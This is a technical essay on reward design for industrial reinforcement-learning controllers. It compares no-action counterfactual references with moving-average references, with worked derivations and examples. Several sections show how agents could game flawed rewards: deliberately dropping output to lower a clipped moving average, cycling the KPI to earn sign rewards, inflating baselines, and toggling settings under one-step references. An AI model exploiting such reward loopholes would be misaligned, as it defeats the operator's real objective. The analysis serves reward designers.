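# Rewarding industrial control agents for change in a performance indicator: no-action counterfactuals and moving-average references

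## Two ways to measure what an agent changed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through trial and reward. The agent acts on a system, receives a number after each action, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In industry, the system may be a wind farm, a chemical reactor or the cooling equipment of a large building. The number usually comes from a key performance indicator (KPI), a measured quantity the operator already cares about, such as power output, energy use or delay. Here k denotes the KPI, signed so that higher is better, so energy use, for example, enters with a minus sign.

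Much of a plant's KPI is determined by factors other than the agent. To reward the agent for its own contribution, a designer can reward a change in the KPI, calculated by subtracting a reference value from it. The reference can be the KPI that would have occurred had the agent done nothing, or a running average of the KPI's past values. The same behaviour earns different total rewards under the two references, so the best behaviour may also differ, even though the references can look interchangeable on a quiet day. No published experiment appears to train one agent under both, so a comparison has to rely on derivations and partial tests.

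### One plant in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A chiller plant cools the water that cools a large building's air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies used to control two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent reads the plant's state, about 50 numbers that include temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. It then chooses an action, a set of twelve values that includes temperature targets and on/off commands. The rule it uses to choose an action from the state is its policy. After each step the agent receives a reward, which here is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

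An action can affect energy use long after the agent takes it, so the agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of the rewards to come. Many designs give later rewards less weight:

return = r(1) + gamma · r(2) + gamma² · r(3) + …

Gamma, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At five-minute steps, a reward one day ahead keeps about 6 percent of its weight with a gamma of 0.99 and 75 percent with a gamma of 0.999. Luo and colleagues set gamma to 1 and cut the sum off at a fixed horizon, partly because facility managers find a horizon easier to understand than discounting. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that an agent running the heating network of a research factory failed to exploit swings in the electricity price. One likely cause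 they list is a discount factor that gave the future too little weight.

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state as the return an agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. A value function gives this value for every state. The chiller agent uses a common variant that gives a value for every pair of state and action. At each step, its neural networks estimate energy use over the horizon for about 100,000 candidate actions. The agent discards those likely to break a comfort or safety limit and, apart from occasional exploration, takes the remaining action with the best score.

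### Why subtract anything

The chiller plant's reward is a level reward, the KPI itself with nothing subtracted. Weather and building load change the plant's energy use whichever controller is running, as Luo and colleagues note, so a poor decision in cool weather can earn more than an excellent one in a heatwave. They still trained on the level and used a reference only afterwards, to compare the agent with the controller it had replaced. Putting the reference into the reward is a bigger step, because whatever the designer subtracts becomes part of the agent's goal. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward function as "the agent's only specification of the goal".

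Engineers who sell energy savings faced the same difficulty long before. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018), a protocol for measuring and verifying savings, explains that savings cannot be metered because they are an absence of consumption. Engineers following the protocol instead estimate how much energy would have been used without the new equipment, given the actual weather and production. They can't check this estimate later by measuring the old plant again. Rockwell, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *M&V Guidelines*, a draft for the US Department of Energy, warn that the old baseline no longer exists once the new equipment is in place. This makes a moving average attractive in practice, because it needs only the KPI's own record.

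Subtracting a reference from a badly chosen KPI does not fix it. In *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) present the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant they built to resemble the control of gas and wind turbines. It uses a level reward of minus consumption minus three times wear. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* objects that such a reward encourages inaction because it contains only penalties. The objection seems overstated, because Hein and colleagues designed the plant so that no fixed setting is best. But where it holds, subtracting a reference would not add the missing benefit to the reward.

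### The rewards, defined

Let k(t) be the KPI after the agent's action at step t − 1. The level reward is then r(t) = k(t).

The no-action references come from research on side effects, where designers penalise an agent for disturbing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, distinguish two counterfactuals: the state of the world had the agent done nothing since the start of the episode, and its state had the agent skipped only its last action. Applied to a KPI, they give two rewards:

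- episode-long no-action reward: r(t) = k(t) − k_never(t), where k_never(t) is the KPI on a parallel course of events in which the agent never acted;
- one-step no-action reward: r(t) = k(t) − k_skip(t), where k_skip(t) is the KPI had the agent skipped its latest action, starting from the state it had actually reached.

Krakovna and colleagues penalize any departure from the counterfactual, whereas a plant operator rewards departures in the right direction. Their method also compares whole states of the world, while a KPI is a single number. Their findings about incentives therefore apply only partly to industrial control.

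k_never is easy to compute in a simulator. *Low impact agency* (2023) writes the counterfactual state as the starting state after t applications of the plant's do-nothing dynamics, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) obtains it by running a copy of the starting state forward without the agent. If the dynamics are partly random, repeated runs end in different states and the reference becomes a distribution, unless the designer applies the same disturbances (outside influences such as weather and demand) to the runs with and without the agent. Another option is to always subtract the starting value. This requires no computation but, as *SafeLife 1.0* notes about using the starting state as a reference, it counts every natural change as an effect of the agent.

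For k_skip, the designer must also decide when to read the KPI. In the Industrial Benchmark, operating cost reaches the reward five to nine steps after the settings that caused it, so a comparison one step after the skipped action would miss that cost. Krakovna and colleagues handle delay by running both branches forward, with the agent inactive in each, and comparing them over time.

The moving-average references use only past readings. An exponentially weighted average updates by

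m(t) = (1 − alpha) · m(t−1) + alpha · k(t),

and the reward is r(t) = k(t) − m(t−1). The smoothing weight alpha, between 0 and 1, is the share of the newest reading in the average. Subtracting m(t) instead of m(t−1) would change only the scale, because k(t) − m(t) equals (1 − alpha) times the reward just given. A fixed-window average w(t−1) takes the mean of the last N readings and gives r(t) = k(t) − w(t−1). At alpha = 1, or N = 1, both shrink to the previous-value reference, with reward r(t) = k(t) − k(t−1).

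The previous-value form already occurs in process control, alongside other reward terms. *HOFLON* (2025) trains an agent to change the grade of paper a simulated machine makes. Its reward combines the one-step fall in tracking error with a term for being close to the target and a penalty for abrupt moves, so the agent is still rewarded for staying near the target once progress has stopped.

A reference inside the reward is part of the objective, so it can change which policy is best. A learner baseline, such as the expected reward that the update rule in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) subtracts while the agent learns, serves to reduce noise without changing the objective.

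### What counts as doing nothing

A running plant has no natural state of inaction, so the designer has to choose one. The simplest choice is to hold the current settings. In the Industrial Benchmark, each action proposes changes to three settings, so an action of zero leaves them unchanged. The KPI may still change, because an outside variable can keep changing. Hein and colleagues compare this variable to the load on a power station or the wind on a turbine.

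No action can also mean letting the settings return to a default. Designers of wind farm agents tend to compare against turbines under ordinary control. For example, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) divides the farm's power by its power without steering. One design can use both meanings. In *Noise Steering* (2026), the agent's actions are increments to each turbine's angle and power setting, but the reward refers to "greedy" control, in which each turbine maximises its own output. If the agent turns a turbine 20 degrees and then leaves it alone, its increments are zero from then on, but the turbine's angle still differs from the one greedy control would set.

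In many plants, the obvious stand-in for no action is the old controller. The agent in the research factory overwrites commands from a rule-based program, which takes over again whenever the temperature of a storage tank leaves its permitted band. Skipping an action there would naturally mean letting the rules act. Literally doing nothing can be dangerous. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that suddenly does nothing while driving a car on a highway. They regard the design of a safe default for continuous control as an open problem. Choosing a default is easier in a plant with a working controller, because its operators already have one they trust.

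Even "the old controller" can be an ambiguous baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a baseline value as the value attained if no one deploys an agent, and treats anything below it as harm. This can differ from the value attained with an idle agent, because preparing for an agent can change the plant. In the chiller trials, engineers tuned the old controller to make the buildings ready, and Luo and colleagues think their agent would have saved more against an average plant than it did against this improved one. If the reference had been the plant without the project, reference performance would have been lower and the measured savings larger.

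### A plant that goes from 100 to 105

In this example, a plant's KPI and its moving averages all start at 100. At step 1 the agent changes a setting, the KPI rises to 105, and the agent holds it there. Weather and demand stay constant, except in the last column of the table, where the weather changes at step 4 and lowers the KPI by 8 with or without the agent.

| Reward | Formula | Steps 1, 2, 3 | Step 4, if weather takes off 8 |
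|---|---|---|---|
| Level | k(t) | 105, 105, 105 | 97 |
| Episode-long no-action | k(t) − k_never(t) | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| One-step no-action (hold the setting) | k(t) − k_skip(t) | 5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Exponential average, alpha = 0.1 | k(t) − m(t−1) | 5, 4.5, 4.05 | −4.4 |
| Fixed window, N = 10 | k(t) − w(t−1) | 5, 4.5, 4 | −4.5 |
| Previous value | k(t) − k(t−1) | 5, 0, 0 | −8 |

Under the episode-long reference, the agent receives a reward of 5 at every step for as long as the improvement lasts. The exponential average gradually rises to the new level. It is 100.5 after step 1 and 100.95 after step 2, and each reward is nine tenths of the one before. Without the weather change or discounting, the total reward never exceeds 5 / 0.1 = 50, however long the plant runs at 105. A smaller alpha spreads the reward over more steps and raises this limit, which would be 500 for an alpha of 0.01. With the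 ten-step window, the rewards total 27.5 and stop after step 10.

The one-step reward falls to zero after step 1 because skipping the latest action would leave the new setting in place. If the agent instead had to resend its command every step, and the plant dropped back to 100 within a step when the command failed to arrive, k_skip would be 100 throughout. The same formula would then give the agent 5 at every step, as the episode-long reference does, because "no action" would now mean letting the setting lapse.

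In this example, the one-step and previous-value rewards are identical in calm weather but differ when the weather changes. The change lowers k(t) and k_skip(t) equally, so it cancels out of the one-step reward. The previous reading of 105 does not reflect the change, so under the previous-value reward the agent receives −8 for something it did not cause.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

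A reward formula and a model of the plant are enough to calculate each policy's reward and identify the best policy, and the results hold for every plant that fits the model. For example, the total of 5 / alpha holds wherever the KPI jumps once and stays at its new level. These calculations do not show whether a learning program with a few months of noisy data will find the best policy.

Simulators can test that, and their large advantage is that a designer can measure k_never exactly by running a second simulated plant with the same disturbances and no agent. But a simulation is less realistic than a real plant. In simulation over 90 days, the heating agent that Lademann and colleagues discuss supplied energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller. On the real network over three days, the agent's energy cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.3 for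 the rule-based controller, and the temperature fell much further below the required level under the agent. This happened even though the simulator had reproduced accumulated electricity and gas use to within 6 percent in a two-day check. Three days from unequal starting conditions are a small sample, but if the ranking of two controllers can reverse between simulation and the real plant, the ranking of two references might too.

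*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) found few trials of reinforcement learning on physical process equipment, and most of those concerned tuning standard controllers or small problems such as connected tanks. The chiller trials are among the more careful tests on working buildings. Luo and colleagues alternated control daily between the agent and the old controller, excluded the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outside temperature and load. Over three months at each site, energy use was 9 percent lower under the agent at one site and 13 percent lower at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

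Such a trial can show that a whole system beat its predecessor, but it is poorly suited to isolating the effect of one part of the design. Luo and colleagues tested no variants of their design because each would have needed its own long run through changing weather. Comparing two references on a working plant would pose the same difficulty, because it would require training two agents and still setting aside days for the old controller.

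## What a moving-average reference gives the agent reason to do

No published source appears to explain how a moving-average reference affects an agent's incentives when the KPI comes from an industrial plant. The derivations below start from the definitions of m(t) and r(t), and readers can check each one by hand.

### Today's KPI is part of tomorrow's reference

Suppose the KPI is one unit higher at a single step and unchanged at every other step. The agent's reward at that step rises by 1. The average then takes in a share alpha of the extra unit, so the reference is higher by alpha at the next step, by alpha(1 − alpha) at the one after, by alpha(1 − alpha)² at the one after that, and so on. Each increase lowers the reward at that step by the same amount. With an alpha of 0.1, the reductions are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Over an infinite horizon these sum to 1, so without discounting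 they cancel the whole gain.

With discounting it keeps a part, because the deductions come later than the gain. Valued at the step of the gain, they total

gamma · alpha + gamma² · alpha(1 − alpha) + gamma³ · alpha(1 − alpha)² + … = gamma · alpha / (1 − gamma + gamma · alpha),

and taking this from 1 leaves the share the agent keeps:

c = (1 − gamma) / (1 − gamma + gamma · alpha).

The reward is linear in the KPI, so the same share applies to every KPI value at every step, and the whole return is

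moving-average return = c · (level return) − m(0) / (1 − gamma + gamma · alpha).

The last term depends only on the average at the start, which the agent cannot change. The equation holds for every run of the plant, whatever the weather does, so it also holds for expected returns. The policy that is best under the level reward is therefore best under the moving-average reward too, and all other policies keep their rank. Only the scale shrinks:

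| Gamma | Approximate look-ahead, 1/(1 − gamma) | Share kept, c, at alpha = 0.1 | 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 step | 0.989 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.526 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.092 | 10.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.0099 | 100.9 |

A short-sighted agent keeps nearly all of the incentive to improve the indicator because it gives little weight to later references. The far-sighted agents that industrial plants usually need keep the least. An agent keeps half when alpha equals (1 − gamma)/gamma, which means the average reaches back about as far as the agent looks ahead. With the chiller plant's five-minute steps and a gamma of 0.999, the average would span about three and a half days.

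Shorter averages shrink the scale further. At a gamma of 0.99, a fixed window of ten readings leaves a share of 0.053, and the previous-value reference leaves 1 − gamma, or 0.01. As gamma approaches 1, the share approaches zero. An agent that maximised its long-run average reward per step would have no basis for choosing between policies that keep the KPI within bounds, since they all earn an average of zero. Reward centering, in which the learning algorithm subtracts an estimate of the average reward, avoids this because it treats the average as a constant when it compares actions.

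### Penalties that keep their full weight

A uniform change of scale would be harmless to the objective, but industrial rewards usually have several terms. A designer might subtract a running average from the KPI and leave a separate penalty for wear as it was:

r(t) = k(t) − m(t−1) − w · wear(t).

The KPI now has only c times its former weight in the return, while the penalty keeps its full weight. Dividing the return by c shows that the agent will act as if the penalty coefficient were w/c. With an alpha of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.99, that is about eleven times the coefficient the designer chose. The Industrial Benchmark weights wear three times as heavily as consumption. If a designer gave consumption a moving-average reference and left wear alone, the agent would weight wear about 33 times as heavily as consumption and would run the plant far more gently than the operator asked for.

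If the extra term is a safety penalty, the mistake at least makes the agent more cautious, but a bonus grows in the same proportion. In HOFLON's reward for the paper machine, if gamma were 0.99, rewarding the one-step fall in tracking error would add only a hundredth of that term's coefficient to the weight on the error itself. The term for being close to the target would then determine almost all of the agent's behaviour.

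The trade-off also becomes sensitive to gamma, which engineers think of as part of the learning method. With the same alpha, raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the agent looks further ahead would increase the effective penalty from 1.9 to 10.9 times its written value. The simplest remedy is to combine the KPI and the penalties first, then subtract a running average of the combined figure, so that all terms shrink together.

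### Episodes that end

Training usually divides the plant's operation into episodes, and some designs, like the chiller agent's, add up rewards over a fixed horizon without discounting. The ranking of policies no longer survives in that case. Because m(t) − m(t−1) equals alpha times k(t) − m(t−1), each reward is the latest change in the average divided by alpha. The changes add up, and the total over T steps is

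r(1) + … + r(T) = (m(T) − m(0)) / alpha.

So the agent's total score depends on the final value of the moving average. A KPI reading taken j steps before the end has a weight of (1 − alpha)^j in that total. With an alpha of 0.1, the last reading has a weight of 1, the reading ten steps earlier 0.35, and the reading 44 steps earlier 0.01. In a day of 288 five-minute steps, about 90 percent of the weight falls on the last 22 steps, or less than two hours.

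A moving-average reference can reward the agent for trading early output for late output, even when total output falls. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the average starts at 100. A plant that stays at 100 gets a reward of 0. Another plant runs at 98 for 15 steps and then at 104 for five. It produces 10 units less in total, but its reward is about +7 because the five high-output steps come last. In a heating network with a storage tank, the agent can make this kind of trade by burning extra fuel early to fill the tank, then drawing on the stored heat near the end of the episode. Under the level reward, it would do so only if the stored heat made up for the extra fuel.

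With a fixed window the weights fall in a straight line, from 1 at the last step to zero N steps earlier, and everything before that counts for nothing. With discounting and an ending together, a reading's weight relative to the level reward is

c + (1 − c) · (gamma(1 − alpha))^j,

which is 1 at the last step and falls towards c far from the end. The end effect is avoidable if the episode is only a convenience and the real plant keeps running. The learning algorithm can then add an estimate of the value beyond the cut instead of treating the cut as the end of everything.

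The previous-value reference is the extreme case. Each reading enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign, so everything between the two ends cancels:

(k(1) − k(0)) + (k(2) − k(1)) + … + (k(T) − k(T−1)) = k(T) − k(0).

Mathematicians call this telescoping, and some designers want it. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that edits persistence diagrams, which are summaries of the shape of a data set, and rewards it for each step's reduction in a cost. If the starting cost is fixed, the agent collects the most reward by reaching the lowest final cost. That is the right goal for a search, where the quality of intermediate results doesn't matter. But a power plant delivers electricity at every step, so its operator would care a great deal about performance along the way.

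*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* also warns that the sum does not telescope exactly when rewards are discounted. This is useful for a plant, because the terms that don't cancel, (1 − gamma) times the discounted KPI at each intermediate step, are the only part of the return that represents ongoing operation.

### Adding a difference to the level

There is an established way to reward progress without changing the goal. Designers often give an agent extra rewards for approaching a distant objective, a practice called reward shaping, and the agent sometimes learns to collect the extras and neglects the objective. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that is always safe. The designer chooses any function P of the state, called a potential, and adds

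gamma · P(next state) − P(current state)

to the original reward. The additions telescope under discounting, because each P enters with a plus sign at one step and cancels at the next, and only the potential of the starting state remains. No policy can gain on another through them. The paper also proves a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the system. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to additions that lacked this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result by characterising the full set of changes that leave the best policies as they were.

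The difference from a moving-average reward is that shaping keeps the level reward and adds to it, while a moving-average reward replaces it. The two are closer than they look, however. If the potential is the running average divided by (1 − gamma + gamma · alpha), a few lines of algebra turn the moving-average reward into

k(t) − m(t−1) = c · k(t) + gamma · P(t) − P(t−1).

The moving-average reward is a level reward at the reduced scale c plus a shaping term, which explains both results above. When gamma is below 1 and the task never ends, the shaping term cannot affect the ranking of policies, which depends only on the reduced level reward. When gamma is 1, c is zero, so only the shaping term remains, and the agent can influence its final value.

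A designer who wants early feedback can therefore keep the whole level reward and add a potential-based shaping term. If the potential is the KPI itself and gamma is 0.99, an agent whose plant goes from 100 to 105 receives 9.95 more at the first step, and 4.95 more at every later step, than one whose plant stays at 100. The discounted total of these differences is 500, the same as under the level reward, but more of it comes when the KPI improves. Penalties also keep their intended weight. The drawback is that the reward again includes the level, with all its dependence on the weather.

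### When a deliberate drop pays

An agent that collects a linear moving-average reward at every step has no reason to hold back on purpose, as people sometimes do when their targets follow their past results. In all the cases above, every KPI value has a weight of zero or more in the return, so lowering one reading and changing nothing else can't raise the return. The agent may still accept a low reading to get a high one later, as with the storage tank. Under an undiscounted previous-value reference, early readings have zero weight, so low readings early on don't reduce the return.

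Small changes to the formula remove this protection. For example, a designer might raise negative rewards to zero so that the agent is not penalized for bad weather. Suppose a plant has run at 105 for so long that its average, with an alpha of 0.1, is also 105. If the agent keeps the KPI there, it earns nothing. If it lets the KPI fall to 95 for ten steps, the clipped reward is still zero, but the average drops to about 98.5. When the agent restores the KPI to 105, it earns 6.5, then 5.9, then 5.3, and about 42 in total over ten steps, even though the plant has lost 100 units of output. Repeating the cycle earns more, about 48 each time once the pattern settles, because the average never fully recovers between drops.

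Designers of some wind turbine agents have rewarded only the direction of change, which also lets an agent earn reward without improving the KPI. Suppose the agent earns +1 when the KPI rises from one step to the next, −1 when it falls and 0 when it stays the same. If the agent repeatedly raises the KPI from 100 to 104 in steps of 1 and then drops it back to 100, the four rises and one fall earn +3 per cycle with no net gain. Holding the KPI steady at 104 earns 0. The linear reward for the same cycle is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. With slower climbs, the average sign reward rises further, towards +1 per step.

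A longer average does not fix this, but it changes the agent's best strategy. Against an exponential average, the agent can run at 105 for nine steps and let the KPI dip, even slightly, for one. The average stays below 105 throughout, so the agent earns nine rewards of +1 and one of −1. In exact arithmetic, a single dip would let the agent earn +1 at every later step, because an exponential average approaches the KPI without ever reaching it. On a real plant, measurement noise soon hides the gap between the two.

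The agent also has reason to lower the KPI at some steps if the average includes steps that the reward leaves out. A designer might reward the agent only during peak hours but average over the whole day, or fill the average during a warm-up period in which the agent already acts but receives no reward. A reading at an unrewarded step affects the return only through later references, so its weight is negative. At an alpha of 0.1, lowering the KPI by 10 just before a rewarded stretch of twelve steps raises the agent's undiscounted return by about 7.2. Electricity customers exploit the same mismatch when they inflate the baseline from which their savings are measured.

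*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Exploring BSM Model Spaces* (2024) raises a related concern about an agent that searches for theories in particle physics. One reward function gives the agent reward for each improvement in a theory's score, and the paper raises the possibility of "reward hacking", in which the agent collects reward through incremental steps around theories that already score well. An alternative gives a fixed reward the first time in an episode that the score passes a milestone, so a sawtooth earns nothing after its first climb. In a plant that operates continuously, however, milestones would reward the agent for reaching a record but give it no reason to hold it.

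### The ratchet principle

In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) analysed a moving reference in which planners base an enterprise's future targets partly on its current performance. Weitzman calls this practice almost universal in economic planning. Performing better earns the enterprise more now but leads to more ambitious targets later, so it has to weigh the two. Weitzman models this choice as an optimisation over many periods under uncertainty, with an explicit rule for how performance changes the target. Because the model deals with the enterprise's best response to that rule, it suits an agent with a fixed reward formula well.

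The enterprise has a cost of effort, which the agent may lack. An agent rewarded only for the KPI minus its average has no reason to reduce its effort, whatever the scale. If the reward also includes a wear or energy penalty, the agent faces the same problem as the manager, and the eleven-fold penalty in the earlier example is then a ratchet effect.

The simplest feedback rule moves the target by a fraction alpha of the latest gap between output and target, which makes the target an exponential average of past output. If the interest rate is i per period and the discount factor is 1/(1 + i), the share c is i/(i + alpha). A manager with a bonus of b per unit would work as hard as one with a fixed target and a bonus of c · b. If i is 1 percent and alpha is 0.1, this is 9 percent of b.

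A recent model gives a different formula. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, study salespeople at a Chilean drinks company with a model that, they write, follows Weitzman. A salesperson earns a commission b on the difference between sales and a goal, and bears a cost that rises with the square of sales. If one more sale today raises the next period's goal by lambda, the best level of sales is

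b · (1 − gamma · lambda) − theta,

where theta stands for the person's taste for leisure and the difficulty of the clients. The bracket plays the part of c, but the two agree only at the extremes, where the ratchet is absent or where the goal is simply the last period's sales. With a ratchet of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.99, the bracket is 0.901 and c is 0.092. The gap arises because lambda counts only the next goal. In an exponential average, a higher goal carries over into the goals after it, and the salesperson goes on paying for the same sale.

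The company's practice looks more like the second case. Bojilov and colleagues estimate how strongly supervisors raised goals by relating the growth of each goal to the ratio of past sales to the past goal, and find an average strength of 0.62. If sales and goals are steady, the other 0.38 of the new goal has to come from the old one, which makes the goal an exponential average of past sales with an alpha of 0.62. The formula that later replaced the supervisors' judgement also spreads a sale over several goals. It sets each month's goal at 25 percent of last month's sales, plus 15 percent of sales the month before, 10 percent of sales the month before that and 50 percent of sales in the same month a year earlier. These shares add up to 100 percent, so every sale is eventually added in full to later goals. With a monthly gamma of 0.99 and a linear commission, a salesperson who expected to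 stay indefinitely would keep 6.5 percent of the commission on an extra sale. The figure would be 75 percent if only the next month's goal were counted.

The two formulas also predict different patterns. Under the bracket, equal increases in ratcheting do equal damage, whereas c falls steeply at first and then flattens. The salespeople's behaviour departs from the bracket's prediction in the direction of c, since moving from no ratcheting to some had twice the effect of moving from average to high. At a monthly gamma of 0.99, however, c would predict a far sharper contrast. People who expect to change supervisors, or who discount the future heavily, would show a milder contrast.

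Real bonus schemes are seldom linear, and the company's commission is no exception. It starts at about 75 percent of the goal and stops rising at 125 percent. A sale beyond either limit earns nothing now and raises later goals, so its weight is negative, as in the clipped reward. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, works through such a case with two periods and a bonus only for performance above the target. In outline, the value of extra effort in the first period is

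(chance of beating the target now) − (share passed into the next target) · (chance of beating that target).

If the chances are 10 and 50 percent and the share is 0.4, the value is negative, and the worker does best to give up on the first period. The share falls when performance is a noisy measure, because a sensible employer then revises the target less. Choosing a small alpha for a noisy KPI helps in the same way. At a gamma of 0.99, lowering alpha from 0.1 to 0.01 raises c from 0.09 to 0.50.

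Even a nonlinear scheme does not always lead the agent to hold back. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton analysed the orthodox bonus scheme of Soviet enterprises and found that the ratchet typically, but not always, kept a bonus-maximising manager below full capacity.

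## What a no-action reference gives the agent reason to do

A moving-average reference includes the agent's own past results. A no-action reference avoids this if the imagined inaction begins at the start of the episode, because nothing the agent does can then change the reference. If the inaction begins only at the previous step, the reference starts from a state the agent produced, so the agent can gain by steering the plant into states where inaction would go badly.

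### A reference the agent cannot move

The episode-long reference k_never(t) depends only on the plant's starting state and on the disturbances. The return is

episode-long return = level return − [k_never(1) + gamma · k_never(2) + gamma² · k_never(3) + …].

The bracket is the same for every policy, so two policies that face the same disturbances differ in return by exactly as much as they do under the level reward. The same is true of their expected returns. Subtracting the reference therefore preserves both the ranking of policies and the size of the differences between them. The agent keeps its whole incentive to improve the KPI, whereas a moving-average reference with an alpha of 0.1 leaves 9 percent of it when gamma is 0.99. A separate wear penalty keeps the weight its designer chose. The result also holds without discounting over a fixed horizon.

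Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) proved a more general result in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. They call part of the state exogenous if the agent does not influence how it evolves. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the exogenous state and a remainder, any policy that is best for the remainder is also best for the whole. Their proof works backwards from the end of the episode. With one step left, the exogenous reward is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. If that is true with h − 1 steps left, it is also true with h, because no action changes future exogenous rewards. An idle copy of the plant fits their definition, since its next state depends only on its present state and the disturbances.

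The proof fails if the agent can influence the supposed disturbances. Suppose a designer simulates an idle chiller plant using the cooling load recorded in the real building. If the agent cools the rooms slowly, occupants may turn down their thermostats and raise the load. The agent's plant then uses, say, 10 units more energy, while the simulated plant, which is less efficient, uses 12 more. The agent's reward rises by 2 even though the building uses more energy.

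It also fails if the agent can influence when the episode ends, because the agent then controls how many reference values are subtracted. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes. In a plant, this change in the agent's incentive may be welcome. Suppose the plant uses 95 units of energy per step under the agent and 100 when idle, and breaching a safety limit ends the episode. Under the level reward, a breach spares the agent a penalty of 95 per step, whereas with the reference subtracted, the agent loses a reward of 5 per step. If the old controller takes over after a breach, a reward of zero from then on is also roughly the right measure of the agent's contribution.

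### Dividing instead of subtracting

Some designers divide performance by the reference, as in the wind farm reward that compares power with and without steering. Division gives a one-unit gain more weight in conditions where the plant would have produced little without the agent's action. This doesn't change the best policy if the agent can choose an action separately for each condition and its choices have no later effects, but it can if the agent must use the same action in several conditions.

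Suppose a wind farm agent has to choose a setting before it knows whether the wind will be light or strong, and both are equally likely.

| | No action | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in light wind (MW) | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Power in strong wind (MW) | 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Sum of differences from no action | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum of ratios to no action | 2 | 2.2 | 2.08 |

Setting B produces more energy, and the agent prefers it under subtraction. Under division the agent prefers setting A, because a gain of 0.4 MW in light wind is 20 percent, while a gain of 0.8 MW in strong wind is only 8 percent. The same conflict arises whenever using a limited resource in one condition leaves less for another, as with stored heat or the number of times a machine can start in a day.

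The distortion becomes extreme when the reference is very small. If the idle farm would produce 0.05 MW, adding 0.05 MW raises the ratio as much as doubling the output of a 10 MW farm. If the KPI is negative, dividing by the reference also makes the ratio fall when performance improves. For example, cutting energy use from 100 to 90 raises the KPI from −100 to −90 but lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.9.

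### A reference that starts from the agent's own state

Over months of operation, an idle copy of the plant can drift far from the real one, so a designer may restart the copy from the real plant's current state every midnight. The agent then influences the next day's reference through the state it leaves at midnight. In a heating network, suppose that filling the storage tank in the evening costs 15 in extra fuel. The next day then costs 90 under the agent and 100 in the idle copy. If the tank is empty at midnight, these costs are 120 and 150. Filling the tank is cheaper overall, at 105 against 120, but the agent's reward is −15 + 10 = −5 if it fills the tank and +30 if it doesn't.

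The one-step reference restarts the comparison at every step. Its return is

one-step return = level return − [k_skip(1) + gamma · k_skip(2) + gamma² · k_skip(3) + …],

and here the bracket depends on the states the agent has reached. At any given step, k_skip is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the reward still ranks the actions correctly by their immediate effect on the KPI. The distortion comes from the agent's choice of which states to enter.

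In the earlier example, the agent earns 5 once for raising the KPI from 100 to 105 and nothing for holding it there, although the level reward would value the improvement at 500 with a gamma of 0.99. Suppose running at 105 also incurs a wear penalty of 0.1 per step, which the designer leaves outside the reference. The discounted penalty adds up to 10, more than the reward of 5, so the agent would reject an improvement with a net value of 490.

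The agent may even earn more reward by repeatedly switching an improvement on and off. Suppose a setting adds 5 to the KPI by day and 2 by night. An agent that turns it on every morning and off every evening earns 5 − 2 = 3 per full day indefinitely, while one that leaves it on earns 5 once. The switching lowers the operator's KPI by 2 at every night-time step. The agent would not choose to switch if it were rewarded at every step against a linear moving average, because no KPI reading would then have a negative weight.

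The agent also has reason to avoid actions that lower output now but raise it later. Cleaning a fouled heat exchanger might reduce output by 20 units during the cleaning and then add 1 unit per step for the next 100 steps. Under the one-step reference, the agent loses 20 in reward and never recovers it, because the exchanger would stay clean whether or not the agent skipped a later action. Conversely, if running a machine hard adds 5 units now and causes a loss of 30 ten steps later, the agent gets a reward of 5 and no penalty for the loss, which by then appears in both k(t) and k_skip(t).

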